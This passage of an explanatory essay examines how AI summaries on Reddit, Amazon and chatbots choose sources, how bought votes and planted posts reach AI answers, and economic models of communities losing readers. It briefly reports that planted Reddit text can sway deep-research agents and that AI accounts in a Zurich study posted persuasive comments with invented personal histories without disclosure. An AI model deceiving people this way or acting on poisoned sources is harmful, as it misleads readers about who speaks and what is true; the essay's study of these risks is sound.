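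Style also affected which comments were selected. A comment one standard deviation more formal had 49% higher odds of selection, while more language describing personal experience, such as "I", the past tense and words for feelings, lowered the odds by 21%. "You should compare the pensions before accepting" is therefore more likely to get into an answer than "I took a job like that and regretted it within a month."

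Reddit's voters also favour formal comments over personal ones, but votes and position explain only 37% of the disadvantage of personal language. The software therefore seems to add to the voters' preference.

Because the study is observational, it can't show that Reddit Answers uses scores directly. The comments with the most votes may simply answer the question best. Goyal and colleagues repeated the analysis with direct replies only and tested how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the results. The findings about votes, formality and personal experience held up.

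### Relying on earlier readers' votes

Suppose someone asks Reddit Answers which headphones to buy. The answer quotes a comment that earlier readers voted to the top, and the person buys the headphones without opening the discussion. They benefited from other people's votes without adding one, so the ranking stays the same for the next person who asks.

This makes it harder for a good new comment to overtake an old one. Suppose an early comment has 30 upvotes, and a better one, written two days later, has 2. If 5% of the people who read both upvote one of them, and 60% of these voters choose the better one, every 100 votes narrow the gap by 20. The better comment then needs 140 votes, or 2,800 readers, to catch up. If 80% of the people with this question read only a summary, it takes 14,000 people for 2,800 of them to read the comments. It could take even longer, because early votes tend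 to attract more votes.

Summaries on Reddit itself may reduce voting more per reader than Google's do, because people who use Reddit's own search are more likely to be members. The links in an answer may restore some of those votes.

A post's score also affects whether Reddit Answers finds the discussion, though less strongly. For each of their questions, Goyal and colleagues knew of one post that contained the same question. Reddit Answers used that post for 36% of the questions from large communities and 43% of those from small ones. Doubling a post's score raised the odds that Reddit Answers used it by roughly 16% in large communities and 11% in small ones.

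New and obscure posts still have some chance of being used, because the choice of sources varies. When the researchers asked the same question three times, the sources were identical for only 27% of questions from large communities and 12% from small ones. But contributors in small communities also compete with posts from larger ones, which made up about two-thirds of the posts used to answer small communities' questions.

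### Chatbots that cite posts with few votes

Other AI tools often cite Reddit posts with few upvotes. *We Analyzed 248K Reddit Posts* (Loktionova, 2025) examined posts cited by Google's AI Mode, ChatGPT's search and the AI search engine Perplexity. The median post had between 5 and 8 upvotes, depending on the tool, and 80% had fewer than 20. Loktionova concludes that popularity doesn't determine which posts get cited. Loktionova's employer, Semrush, sells tools for tracking how often AI answers mention a brand.

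But the study didn't include posts the tools had left out. About half of all Reddit posts in August 2014 ended with no net upvotes, according to Olson's count, so a post with 5 to 8 may well be more popular than most. The study counted votes on posts, whereas the strongest effect in Goyal and colleagues' audit concerns the ranking of comments within a discussion. Five upvotes can be enough to put a comment at the top of a quiet thread.

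A contributor probably doesn't need thousands of votes to reach the readers of AI answers. A few votes from the first people to read a discussion may be enough, which would make those votes matter a great deal.

Many of the votes are also old. The posts in Loktionova's study were about 900 days old on average, so a typical one dates from the spring of 2023, a year before Google introduced AI Overviews to all Americans. The people who voted on it in its first days had no AI Overview to read instead. A post written today may get fewer readers in its first days, and the study can't show how AI tools will treat such posts.

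Once a post gets into AI answers, it may stay there. SE Ranking's *Why Reddit now belongs in your AI search visibility strategy* describes an experiment that ran the same searches in six rounds and recorded 7,307 citations of Reddit posts. 42 posts, 9% of those tracked, appeared in all six rounds and received about 48% of the citations. Some of this concentration comes from repeating the same searches. When Goyal and colleagues asked a much wider range of questions, the most-used 1% of posts appeared in only about 5% of answers from large communities.

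### Fake reviews in Amazon's summaries

Software that summarises product reviews may look for what many of them have in common. Amazon's software first picks out keywords that many reviews mention, such as "battery life". It then works out whether the reviews that mention each keyword are positive or negative about it, and a small language model turns the results into a paragraph. A review that mentions none of the keywords doesn't count towards the results or the paragraph.

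Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that this method gives fake reviews too much weight. A genuine customer may write about a strap that broke on a camping trip, while someone paid to praise a product they hardly know tends to mention the same general merits as other paid reviewers. In an archive of Amazon reviews that earlier research had sorted into likely fake and likely genuine, the fake reviews were longer (61 words compared with 45), more positive and more alike. When they used a common method to find shared themes, 50% of the fake reviews fitted one, compared with 42% of the genuine reviews.

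On these figures, the distortion would be modest. If 30 of a product's 100 reviews are fake, about 15 of them and 29 of the genuine ones would count towards the summary, so fake reviews would make up 34% of its material instead of 30%. They would also make the summary more positive than the star rating, because they are more enthusiastic than genuine reviews with the same number of stars.

Zhai and Ching collected data on 16,921 products in September 2025 to see what Amazon's own software does. They couldn't tell which reviews were fake, so they used two indirect signs. Products that Amazon sells itself are unlikely to have fake reviews, because Amazon almost never buys fake reviews. Products with a grade of C or worse from RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews, are more likely to have them.

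For each product, the researchers added up how many reviews mentioned each of Amazon's keywords and divided the total by the number of reviews. A review that mentioned two keywords counted twice. The result was 0.74 for products with poor grades and 0.40 for the rest. Some of this gap may come from the grading method, because RateBud's grades take the text of reviews into account and might penalise reviews that resemble one another.

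The summaries of suspected products were also more favourable. Zhai and Ching compared products from outside sellers in the same category, with similar ratings and on the same page of search results. On a scale from −1 to 1, the keywords of suspected products were about 0.04 more positive. When a language model predicted ratings from the summary paragraphs alone, its predictions were about a tenth of a star higher for suspected products.

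The researchers also checked whether the difference between Amazon's own products and other sellers' held for expensive products. Sellers usually refund the purchase price to anyone who writes them a fake review, so faking reviews of a $200 product costs much more than faking reviews of a $20 one. The difference disappeared among products above about $100, as expected if fake reviews caused it.

Their last test used Amazon's sales ranks, where a lower number means better sales. After Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, the rank numbers of suspected products fell by around 20% relative to other products, which would take a product from 1,000th place to about 800th. The rank numbers of products sold by Amazon rose by around 10%.

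This is the weakest of the results. A 20% change in rank isn't a 20% change in sales, and the grades date from two years after the summaries began. A seller who started buying reviews in late 2023 would have sold more because of them and later received a poor grade, even if the summaries had no effect.

### What a careful reader would notice

Someone scrolling through reviews might become suspicious if ten of them praise the same three features in nearly the same words. Software that looks for common themes is more likely to include those features in its summary because they are repeated. A careful reader can also open a reviewer's profile, see that they have given five stars to 40 phone chargers, and ignore the review. But when a summary of the noodle restaurant's reviews mentions slow service, the complaint could come from Ana or from somebody who has never eaten there.

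Reddit Answers keeps more of this information than a plain paragraph would, since it quotes comments and labels each quotation with the name of the community. But the text around the quotations sounds much less personal than its sources. Words such as "I" and "my" make up 3.3% of the quoted comments and 0.06% of the answers. An answer may turn "this drug made me dizzy for a week" into "this drug can cause dizziness", so the reader can't tell whether the claim comes from one patient or dozens.

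AI summaries are also less likely to include dissenting opinions. Reddit Answers used few comments with a score of zero or below, and it rarely used comments that Reddit marks as controversial because they divide voters. Controversial comments were about one-sixth as common among the comments it selected as among the others. Leaving out downvoted comments often does no harm, because people downvote many comments for being wrong or abusive. But if 19 people recommend a landlord and one describes losing a deposit, a reader would want to know about the deposit even if the landlord's friends had downvoted the comment.

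### Bought votes and planted posts

If a few votes can help get a post into an AI answer, they are worth buying. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists prices that sellers advertised on 2 November 2026. An upvote cost 2 cents, a comment from an established account 20 cents, and an account registered in 2022 about 56 cents. At that price per upvote, the 5 to 8 upvotes on the median post in Loktionova's study would cost 10 to 16 cents. Novaknown is a small website, and advertised prices don't show whether sellers deliver the votes or whether Reddit removes them.

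Companies have been trying to influence chatbots through Reddit since at least October 2025, when *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (Axios, 2025) reported that brands and news publishers were opening accounts there to supply chatbots with material. Companies can do this openly, but some hide who they are. In May 2026, the moderators of a community for biohackers, who experiment with supplements and drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies were using the community to get into AI answers (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). The ban also affects honest members who want to discuss those treatments.

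Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM helps brands get into AI answers, said that ChatGPT had cited some of the company's Reddit posts within a day, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). She also said that Reddit had since removed some of them and that the company has to keep producing new ones. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested three AI tools that research a topic and write a report on it. It found that 17% to 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites where anyone can post, mostly Reddit, and that text planted on such sites can sway the tools' reports.

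A planted recommendation once had to convince the thread's readers, some of whom would check the author's history, reply that the account only praised one brand, or report it. Reddit still depends on such people, since volunteer moderators made more than 52% of its removals in the second half of 2025. Some of Ahmed's clients have avoided other people's moderators by starting their own communities, where they decide what stays up.

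Reddit also removes fake votes automatically. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* reports that its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in June 2026 that it revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day. The number shows that vote manipulation is common, but not how much of it Reddit misses or how quickly Reddit removes the votes it catches. Speed matters if a chatbot can cite a post within a day.

### AI accounts that earned karma

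Software can also earn votes from real people. The blogger Simon Willison reports that researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 in ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments, and according to Novaknown, they won 137 deltas.

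They also collected more than 10,000 comment karma between them, or nearly six points per comment. The researchers' draft paper estimated that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human comments, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The draft also said that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

The accounts' comments included invented personal histories, such as those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. In a note quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it but had written none themselves. They also admitted breaking the community's rules. They abandoned the study after a public outcry, and the accounts have since lost access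 to Reddit.

The AI accounts on ChangeMyView earned genuine votes, but those votes didn't show that the experiences in the comments were real. ChangeMyView rewards good arguments, which language models write well, so AI accounts might earn less karma in a community about repairing boilers. Still, someone who wants accounts with a good reputation may no longer need to buy them. Readers could at least look through an account's history for contradictions, but a summary that rewrites the account's comments in an impersonal style removes that chance.

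### Whether platforms can judge sources better than readers

Hurried readers aren't much of a safeguard either. Few people open reviewers' profiles, and Reddit users often vote on posts they haven't opened. A platform can detect patterns that readers can't see, such as a hundred accounts that always vote for the same posts within minutes of one another, and discard those votes before readers or AI systems use them. It can also give more weight to reviewers who have been accurate in the past, as the rating method by Dai, Jin, Lee and Luca does.

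Reddit Answers seems to correct one small bias in voting. Voters slightly favour toxic comments, but among comments with similar scores and positions, the software was less likely to choose the toxic ones. Amazon's problem is harder to fix, because software that is better at finding common themes would also be better at finding those that fake reviews share. Zhai and Ching warn that simply making the current software more accurate would worsen the bias. Amazon would need software that treats near-identical praise as a sign of possible fakery.

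AI companies can also rely less on a site that attracts manipulation. ChatGPT cited Reddit far less after September 2025, and Sergei Rogulin, a Semrush executive, said this had made ChatGPT harder to manipulate. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell again in August 2026, from 3.8% to about 0.5% within days. OpenAI has not explained either drop. It may have wanted to keep out planted posts, but honest contributors also lost most of their audience on ChatGPT, however many votes they had.

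So far, there is little sign that summaries use contributors' status. The people whose comments Reddit Answers selected had about twice as much karma as others in the same discussions, but mostly because their comments already had more votes and better positions. Overall, karma had no statistically significant association with selection. Older accounts had a slight advantage. Moderators' comments were less likely to appear. Comments from people who pay for Reddit Premium were also less likely to appear, though the reason isn't obvious.

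Zhai and Ching's account of Amazon's software includes no step that gives extra weight to Vine Voices or other trusted reviewers. Neither study tested whether Yelp's summaries favour Elite members, although Yelp has a good reason to favour them if their ratings are more precise.

On Reddit, a good reputation seems to help a comment get into an AI answer mainly by winning votes for it. A respected contributor whose new comment gets no votes has little advantage over a stranger, even if regulars in that community would have recognised the name and read the comment first.

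## Models of a community that loses its readers

In 2015 the researcher Dario Taraborelli described a "paradox of reuse". Wachs and colleagues summarise it this way: the more useful a site's content becomes to outside services, the less reason people have to visit the site and join the community that writes it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn of a similar loop for AI answers, even on sites that sell no advertising, because contributors get less recognition when their audience shrinks. In 2026 several economists built models of how such a loop might work and where it might stop.

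### The argument for collapse

Applied to a forum or a review site, the argument has five premises:

1. Ratings come from people who read the contributions.
2. AI summaries reduce the number of readers.
3. Fewer ratings make it harder to tell which contributions are good, and give contributors less reward for writing.
4. Contributors therefore leave.
5. Nothing else does the work that the ratings did.

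In these models, the community shrinks, which leaves less to read and fewer people to vote, so it keeps shrinking until little is left.

All five premises could be true of a community that only gets somewhat smaller. A collapse also requires strong enough feedback, in which people leave because others have left. If summaries drive away 10% of a forum's contributors, who were also its voters, and every ten departures cause four more, the losses are 10% + 4% + 1.6% and so on, for a total of about 17%. If every ten departures cause ten more, the decline continues until nobody is left.

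### The first vote

Suppose each reader of a post votes for it with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The chance that a post with n readers gets at least one vote is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Readers before summaries | Chance of at least one vote | With 38% fewer readers | With 90% fewer readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 12% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 46% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 63% |

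The 38% column uses the drop in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured on searches with an AI Overview. The 90% column represents a subject that people mostly ask chatbots about. Both columns probably exaggerate the loss of votes, because many of the missing visitors couldn't have voted anyway.

The average number of votes falls by the same percentage for every post, but the chance of getting any vote falls much more for posts with few readers. Wachs and colleagues found no measurable benefit from a second upvote. If most of the motivation comes from the first vote, losing 38% of readers will hardly discourage someone who has 1,000 per post. Newcomers and people who answer obscure questions will be discouraged first.

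The upvote experiments suggest that the immediate effect would still be modest. Suppose a first vote raises the share of contributors who come back by 4.2 percentage points, as the extra vote did in Jiang's experiment. If the chance of getting a first vote fell from 63% to 10%, that share would drop by about 2.2 points (0.53 × 4.2), from somewhat under a third. But others were still voting on the site in that experiment, and someone who posts for months without a vote may react more strongly.

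Rankings also lose the most accuracy where there were few votes to begin with. In the earlier example, independent voters each pick the better of two posts 55% of the time. If 101 votes drop to 63, the better post's chance of winning falls from 84% to 79%, and if they drop to 11, it falls to 63%. But if there were 1,001 votes at the start, losing 38% lowers the chance only from 99.9% to 99.4%.

### When a visit pays for content and helps to rank it

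*AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) models an AI platform that answers questions with information from publishers' websites and sends only some of its users to those sites. Each visit brings the publisher money for new content and produces evidence about the quality of the source. If the platform gives too little weight to the content it will need in future, it sends too few users to publishers.

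Information that is costly to produce can then become "subcritical", like a nuclear reaction that can't sustain itself. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 articles bring in enough money to pay for 95 new ones when the old ones go out of date. After ten rounds, only 60 articles are left. In Chan's model, this decline can happen even if publishers are truthful, the AI's answers are accurate and users are rational, so making the AI more accurate wouldn't solve the problem.

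The decline can also reinforce itself. Fewer visits provide less evidence about which sources are good, so ordinary search results get worse, more people turn to AI, and visits fall again. A Reddit upvote similarly both rewards the author and helps other people find the comment, so losing votes could do both kinds of damage in premise 3.

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, gives an explicit condition for survival in a similar model. Let e be the share of a page's value that an AI search engine keeps without sending a visit back. Publishers' income pays for new content at a rate n(e), which falls as e rises. Existing content loses its value at a rate λ(e), which rises with e because publishers switch to things that are harder to summarise but date quickly, such as live data. If n(e) is greater than λ(e), the amount of content that search engines can still read settles at

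K × (1 − λ(e) ÷ n(e)),

where K is the largest amount the web could hold. Otherwise it shrinks towards nothing.

The table uses invented rates, n(e) = 0.5 × (1 − e) and λ(e) = 0.1 + 0.1e, and leaves out publishers who block AI crawlers.

| Share of value the search engine keeps (e) | Rate of new content | Rate of decay | Content in the long run, as a share of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 80% |
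| 38% | 0.31 | 0.14 | 55% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 67% or more | 0.17 or less | 0.17 or more | None |

The same process leads to a smaller but stable web on one side of the threshold and to extinction on the other, so we can't predict the outcome from the premises alone. Blocking crawlers makes matters worse for everyone who relies on open content, because in Peyronnet's model the best publishers, which can earn the most from subscriptions or licences, block first. Competition between AI search engines doesn't help either. Peyronnet proves that, under a technical condition, adding engines never lowers the share they keep, and that this share approaches the threshold as the number of engines grows.

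These models fit newspapers better than Reddit commenters, because commenters earn no money from visits. Reddit does, so it could run short of money while its commenters still enjoyed writing, or lose its commenters while its finances were sound.

Both models would also fail if AI answers sent enough readers to the original sites, which is the best objection to premise 2. Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues present a model in *Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?* in which summaries make each person less likely to click but can still raise total visits, because more people come across the site. For example, a site gets 100 visits if 1,000 people see its link and 10% click, but 120 if a summary shows the link to 2,000 people and 6% click. Zhang and colleagues found extra commenters on Reddit, which is consistent with this model, but the gain faded after Google launched AI Mode.

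### When software has users but no visitors

Open-source software, which is code that anyone may use and change, has a similar problem. Many of its maintainers get little or no money from users, but they may gain a reputation, job offers or consulting work from people who read their documentation and report bugs. In "vibe coding", someone describes a program in plain English and an AI agent writes it, often choosing open-source packages that the person never looks at.

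Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, model what this does to the supply of packages. A developer first pays the cost of building a package without knowing how good it will be. Having seen the result, the developer shares it if the expected reward covers the cost of documenting and maintaining it. Users choose a package, then decide whether to work with it directly or through an AI agent. If a share v of them use AI, the reward per user is

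(1 − v) × the reward before AI.

AI also makes new packages easier to build, which encourages developers. The table compares the two effects using the paper's formulas and preferred parameter values, with v at 70%.

| Change from a world without AI | Only developers use AI | Users also work through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Packages built | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
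| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

AI therefore helps as long as users still visit the projects themselves. If 70% of them stop, the reward falls by 70%, while AI reduces the cost of building a package by only about 12%. Koren and colleagues calculate that fewer packages would be built if the reward fell by more than 11%.

Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for designing web pages, shows that a product's use can grow while visits to its documentation fall. Its downloads have risen steadily, but its creator reported in early 2026 that documentation visits had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and that revenue was down by nearly 80%. This is a single project, and its revenue may have fallen for other reasons too.

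The model's result follows almost directly from the assumption that only direct users reward maintainers. It would fail if enough of the reward came from other sources, such as grants, licences for large companies or an employer who pays for the maintainer's time. With 70% of users working through AI, those sources would have to provide about 84% of the reward. Organisations already contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as their employees' work. Koren and colleagues think such funding is well below 84% of the total for many kinds of software.

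Some of a maintainer's reputation may also survive. If an AI agent downloads a package, the package's download count still rises, and a future employer can see that count. A Reddit commenter has no equivalent, because a chatbot can use a comment thousands of times without adding to the commenter's karma.

### When questions never become public

*When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation* (Sun, 2026) models how a public archive of answers changes when people often solve their problems with a chatbot instead. A programmer with an unusual problem may get an answer as good as one from Stack Overflow, but the next person with the same problem can't find it.

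Everyone in the model has a problem to solve and first tries to solve it privately, with or without AI. Someone who fails posts a question if

chance of getting an answer × value of the answer

is at least as great as the trouble of posting. People also choose between answering other people's questions and doing their own work. Some questions are routine, and answering them adds nothing to the archive. Others are new, and a public answer to one helps later users. The archive changes according to

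next archive = (1 − λ) × current archive + new problems solved in public,

where λ is now the share of the archive that goes out of date in each period. The archive stops shrinking when the new solutions exactly replace the outdated ones.

AI reduces the number of questions people post, but that alone should make each remaining question more likely to get an answer, because fewer questions compete for the same answerers. The remaining questions are also more likely to be new ones, which some people are keener to answer. On the other hand, AI makes people's own work more productive, so fewer of them spend time answering. When a site has more questions than answerers, the chance of an answer changes by a factor of

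(change in answerers × change in their willingness) ÷ change in questions.

For example, suppose the number of questions halves and answerers become 10% more likely to answer a question they see. If 60% of the answerers stay, the chance of an answer rises by 32%, since 0.6 × 1.1 ÷ 0.5 = 1.32. If only 40% stay, it falls by 12%.

Researchers can use this to test whether answerers have left. If a site gets fewer questions and each question also becomes less likely to get an answer, people asking chatbots instead can't be the whole explanation. Sun notes that research on Stack Overflow clearly shows a drop in questions but hasn't yet established whether the chance of getting an answer also fell.

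In Sun's numerical example, 15% of the archive goes out of date each period. The archive settles at a size of 2.64 without AI and 1.55 with AI, which is 41% smaller. If it falls below about 0.15, it is too thin to help people write answers and dwindles away. AI barely changes this minimum, and the smaller archive is still about ten times as large, so the community shrinks without collapsing. However, a smaller shock would now be enough to push the archive below the minimum.

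The stability arises partly because the AI tools in the model learn from the archive. A larger archive improves the tools, which gives people more reason to work alone. As the archive shrinks, the tools get worse, so some of the lost contributors may return.

In Sun's model, people stop answering because their own work now pays better. AI doesn't take away their audience or change the private benefit of answering, in which Sun combines reputation, enjoyment and the wish to return a favour. If people also lost their readers, the decline would presumably be larger.

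A small extension, which is not Sun's, shows how losing readers could reduce the number of answers. Suppose the effort of answering a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Someone who values the growth of the archive at 1 and gets a private benefit of 3 will answer if the effort is at most 4, which happens 40% of the time. If losing readers lowers the private benefit to 2, that person will answer only 30% of the time. This removes a quarter of the answers, in addition to those lost because people stopped visiting.

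The model fits people who see answering as an alternative to their own work. It would fail for people who come to a forum for companionship, since a tool that makes them more productive doesn't replace their friends. This is also a good objection to premise 4, and it is consistent with the fact that Reddit's software communities haven't declined. In Sun's model, a forum with many routine questions is also more vulnerable than one with few, so Stack Overflow should decline more than MathOverflow, a similar site for research mathematics.

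### Which premises carry the conclusion

| Premise | Chan | Koren and colleagues | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ratings come from readers | Needed, with visits in place of ratings | Needed for the reward only | Not needed |
| 2. AI reduces the number of readers | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| 3. The signal and the reward get weaker | Both | Reward only | Neither |
| 4. Contributors leave or produce less | Needed | Needed | Needed |
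| 5. Nothing replaces what was lost | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Only premises 4 and 5 matter in all three models. In Sun's model, the community shrinks even without premises 1 to 3, so a site could keep the same number of votes per answer and still lose most of its questions and many of its answerers. A forum could also lose most of its readers and carry on if its contributors had other reasons to stay.

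Premise 1 is false for reputations that come from customers, such as an eBay seller's or a restaurant's. The argument therefore applies much more to Ana's standing as a reviewer than to the noodle restaurant's star rating, although summaries may still affect how many customers write reviews.

The first-vote calculation is an objection to premise 3, because a popular post can lose many votes before its ranking or its author's motivation changes much. But a forum that depends on newcomers remains vulnerable, because its popular contributors will eventually leave and newcomers will have to replace them.

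Premise 4 also overlooks the help that AI gives to writers. Kim and colleagues point out that it can draft, explain and translate, which may allow people to answer questions who couldn't before. Krasowski (2026), in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, models this together with the loss of readers. In the model, the number of contributions changes by a factor of

share of readers who remain ÷ share of the writing cost that remains.

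If 38% of readers leave and AI halves the effort of writing, contributions rise by 24%, because 0.62 ÷ 0.5 = 1.24. Contributions stay the same if effort and the number of readers fall by the same percentage.

But with 62% of the readers and 124% of the contributions, each contribution has half as many readers as before. In the earlier example, a post that had 100 readers would now have 50, and its chance of getting a vote would fall from 63% to 39%. When writing takes less effort, a site can therefore stay full of new material while it becomes harder for any one contributor to build a reputation.

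The additional contributions are also of lower quality in Krasowski's model, because the effort of writing used to keep the weakest ones out. What people read, including AI answers, gets worse at first as AI improves. It gets better again once the AI is good enough at combining sources, and can eventually be better than it was without AI. Readers could then be well served even if few contributors have a reputation.

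Contributors may also leave before their readers do. Wachs and colleagues cite a study of Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures that anyone may use. After the site included some photographers' work in a dataset for training AI, those photographers uploaded fewer pictures and were more likely to leave. They had not lost their audience to AI summaries, so they may have objected to the use of their work for training.

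Premise 5 is the hardest to judge from models, because each model leaves out most of what a site might try. Chan thinks a lasting repair would have to replace both the money and the evidence of quality that visits used to provide. Sun considers asking people to publish the solutions they reach with AI. In the numerical example, publishing solutions to slightly more than half of the new problems that AI solves privately would remove the minimum below which the archive dies out. It would not bring back the people who used to answer questions, and somebody would still have to check which published solutions were right.

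## What could stand in for readers' votes

A reader's vote is both evidence of a comment's quality and a reward for its author. A site that loses votes could look for replacements for both. How well each replacement works depends on who observes whether a contribution is good, what the contributor gets, and how people can cheat.

| Replacement | Who or what observes quality | What the contributor gets | How people can cheat |
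|---|---|---|---|
| AI moderation | A language model, from the text alone | A post that stays up | Rewriting an advertisement until it passes |
| Credit in AI answers | Software that picks sources | A quotation or link, sometimes a name | Planting posts, repeating searches |
| Payment | Whoever measures use | Money | Mass-producing text |
| Purchases and returns | Customers | Usually nothing | Refunding fake customers |
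| Peer prediction | Other raters | Points or money | Agreeing on what to report |
| Human verification | Nobody | Some protection from fake accounts | Renting out verified accounts |
| Ratings by AI agents | Agents that have used the contribution | A count of successful uses | Running thousands of agents |

### AI moderation and the reduced role of karma

On 5 August 2026 Reddit announced wider access to Rules Hub, in which language models help to enforce a community's rules. Moderators still write the rules and, according to Reddit's announcement (quoted in Social Media Today), choose which ones the software enforces and whether it removes a suspect post, filters it or queues it for review. AutoModerator usually looks for specific words or patterns, whereas Rules Hub checks whether a post violates the intent of a rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*).

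Reddit also said that new users encounter "invisible barriers like account age and karma thresholds", and that it wants communities to rely less on both. Begeek connects this to Reddit's aim of turning its 500 million weekly users into daily ones. Karma won't disappear, and some of Reddit's automatic tools use it too. When Reddit introduced its Reputation Filter against spam, it listed karma among the filter's signals and said that moderators reverse the filter's removals less often than AutoModerator's removals for low karma or new accounts. Karma therefore seems more useful as one signal among several than as a fixed entry requirement.

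A karma threshold blocks everyone below it, while software that reads each post can try to separate spammers from genuine newcomers. Suppose 1,000 people without karma each try to post once, and 300 of them are spammers. A threshold blocks all 300 spammers, along with 700 genuine newcomers. A filter that catches 90% of spam and wrongly removes 5% of genuine posts would let 30 spammers through but block only 35 genuine newcomers.

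Rules Hub may not be very accurate yet. One moderator quoted by Scott, in *Reddit mods*, said it could enforce only two of their community's eight rules, and a Reddit vice-president conceded it was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator. Reddit has so far offered it mainly to new communities, communities without AutoModerator settings and moderators who signed up for early access, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Reddit's announcements. Reddit has also promised not to change how communities currently enforce their rules until it has tested the replacements with moderators, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026).

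Even a perfect version of Rules Hub would replace only some of what votes do, because it controls whether a comment may stay up, not whether it ranks above the others in the discussion. A language model can detect an insult in a restaurant review, but it can't determine whether the food was good. In July 2026 Reddit still listed voting as one of three layers of protection, along with its own staff and volunteer moderators, because users quickly downvote poor or manipulative posts.

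Newcomers could gain a lot from AI moderation, since nobody can upvote a post that AutoModerator has removed. For established users, karma would become less useful. Jiang's results for Stack Overflow suggest this might not discourage many of them, since privileges weren't the main reason people answered there. Lower karma thresholds should also reduce demand for purchased high-karma accounts. But a spammer can ask another language model to rewrite an advertisement until it seems to follow the rules.

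### Credit inside the answer

In May 2026 Google added an "Expert Advice" section to AI Overviews and AI Mode. It shows opinions from forums and social media and can name the community a Reddit quotation came from, according to PYMNTS's *The Review Economy Just Became the Recommendation Economy*. Reddit is testing product pages that combine an AI summary with direct quotations, much as Reddit Answers does.

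An AI tool's quotation of a comment is weak evidence that the comment is good if the tool chose it for its votes. When a comment has 50 upvotes and the tool quotes it to 1,000 people, those people haven't given their opinions of it. Few of them will vote on it either, because few people click on the sources of an AI answer.

The author might still like to know about those 1,000 people. Contributors on the Chinese Wikipedia wrote less after losing much of their audience, although they had never received votes. But a citation doesn't seem to appear on the contributor's record. Reddit's monthly changelogs from July to October 2026 describe several tests of AI search and product summaries, but they don't mention adding citations to karma or notifying the people quoted. Reddit does provide figures on reach and engagement in Reddit Pro, its tools for businesses and other organisations.

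A private message such as "Your comment helped to answer 40 questions this week" could restore some of the lost sense of an audience, even if it didn't measure quality accurately. If Reddit instead added the 40 citations to the author's public karma, people would have a reason to repeat searches that cite their own posts. Most contributors might never receive a message, though, if citations are as concentrated on a few posts as they were in SE Ranking's searches.

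A community's name also gives its members little individual credit. Someone who sees several good quotations from the same cooking forum may learn to trust the forum, but won't recognise the person who wrote them. Google's label therefore helps Reddit's reputation more than any contributor's.

### Paying for what AI uses

Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its content. An analyst estimates that OpenAI's licence could add $40 million to $50 million, according to Fast Company Middle East. This money goes to the company, while its moderators are unpaid. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the media, in which large publishers negotiate confidential deals while local newspapers and individual creators are "effectively absent" from the market.

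Sharing Reddit's licence income equally would not change much for its users. If the two licences together bring in $110 million a year and Reddit divided all of it among the 52.6 million members who visited daily in the second quarter of 2026, each would get about $2. Paying people according to use would give more to those whose comments appear in AI answers, but somebody would have to measure that use.

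Chan proposes "visitor-replacement royalties", which would compensate websites for visits that AI answers displace. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI overviews displaced about 230 visits for every 1,000 searches on which they appeared. At a hypothetical rate of one cent per visit, the royalty for those 1,000 searches would be $2.30. If the overviews all drew on the same ten comments from one forum, and the forum passed on half of the money, each commenter would get about 12 cents.

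Chan also proposes audited provenance, human-information audits and "keystone-topic compensation". Audited provenance would presumably let outsiders check which sources an answer drew on, and human-information audits would presumably let them check whether the information came from people. Both would help replace the evidence that visits used to provide. Keystone-topic compensation would presumably direct extra money to subjects on which much other information depends.

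Licences may not protect a site's audience. According to Brookings, publishers with AI licences at first received more clicks from AI tools than publishers without them, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025. Yelp once licensed its data to Google. PYMNTS reports that the deal collapsed after Google began summarising restaurant recommendations in a way that gave people less reason to visit Yelp.

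Payment might also weaken people's other reasons for contributing, an effect economists call crowding out. Someone who enjoys helping strangers may enjoy it less when paid 12 cents to do it. This could be why BoardGameGeek's users wrote less after the site paid them, although they may have relaxed after reaching a target. Airbnb's coupon, by contrast, brought in useful reviews from less satisfied guests who would not otherwise have written one.

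These results are compatible. A guest who didn't intend to write a review has little motivation for a coupon to displace, whereas a regular forum contributor already has reasons to write, which payment could weaken. It therefore seems safer to pay for reviews that would otherwise go unwritten than to pay for every comment.

Paying contributors nothing also has risks. Brookings cites a European Parliament study that found creators tend to produce less when they discover that AI companies have trained on their work without paying them. The photographers on Unsplash reacted the same way. Some contributors may be happy to work for free only if nobody else sells the result.

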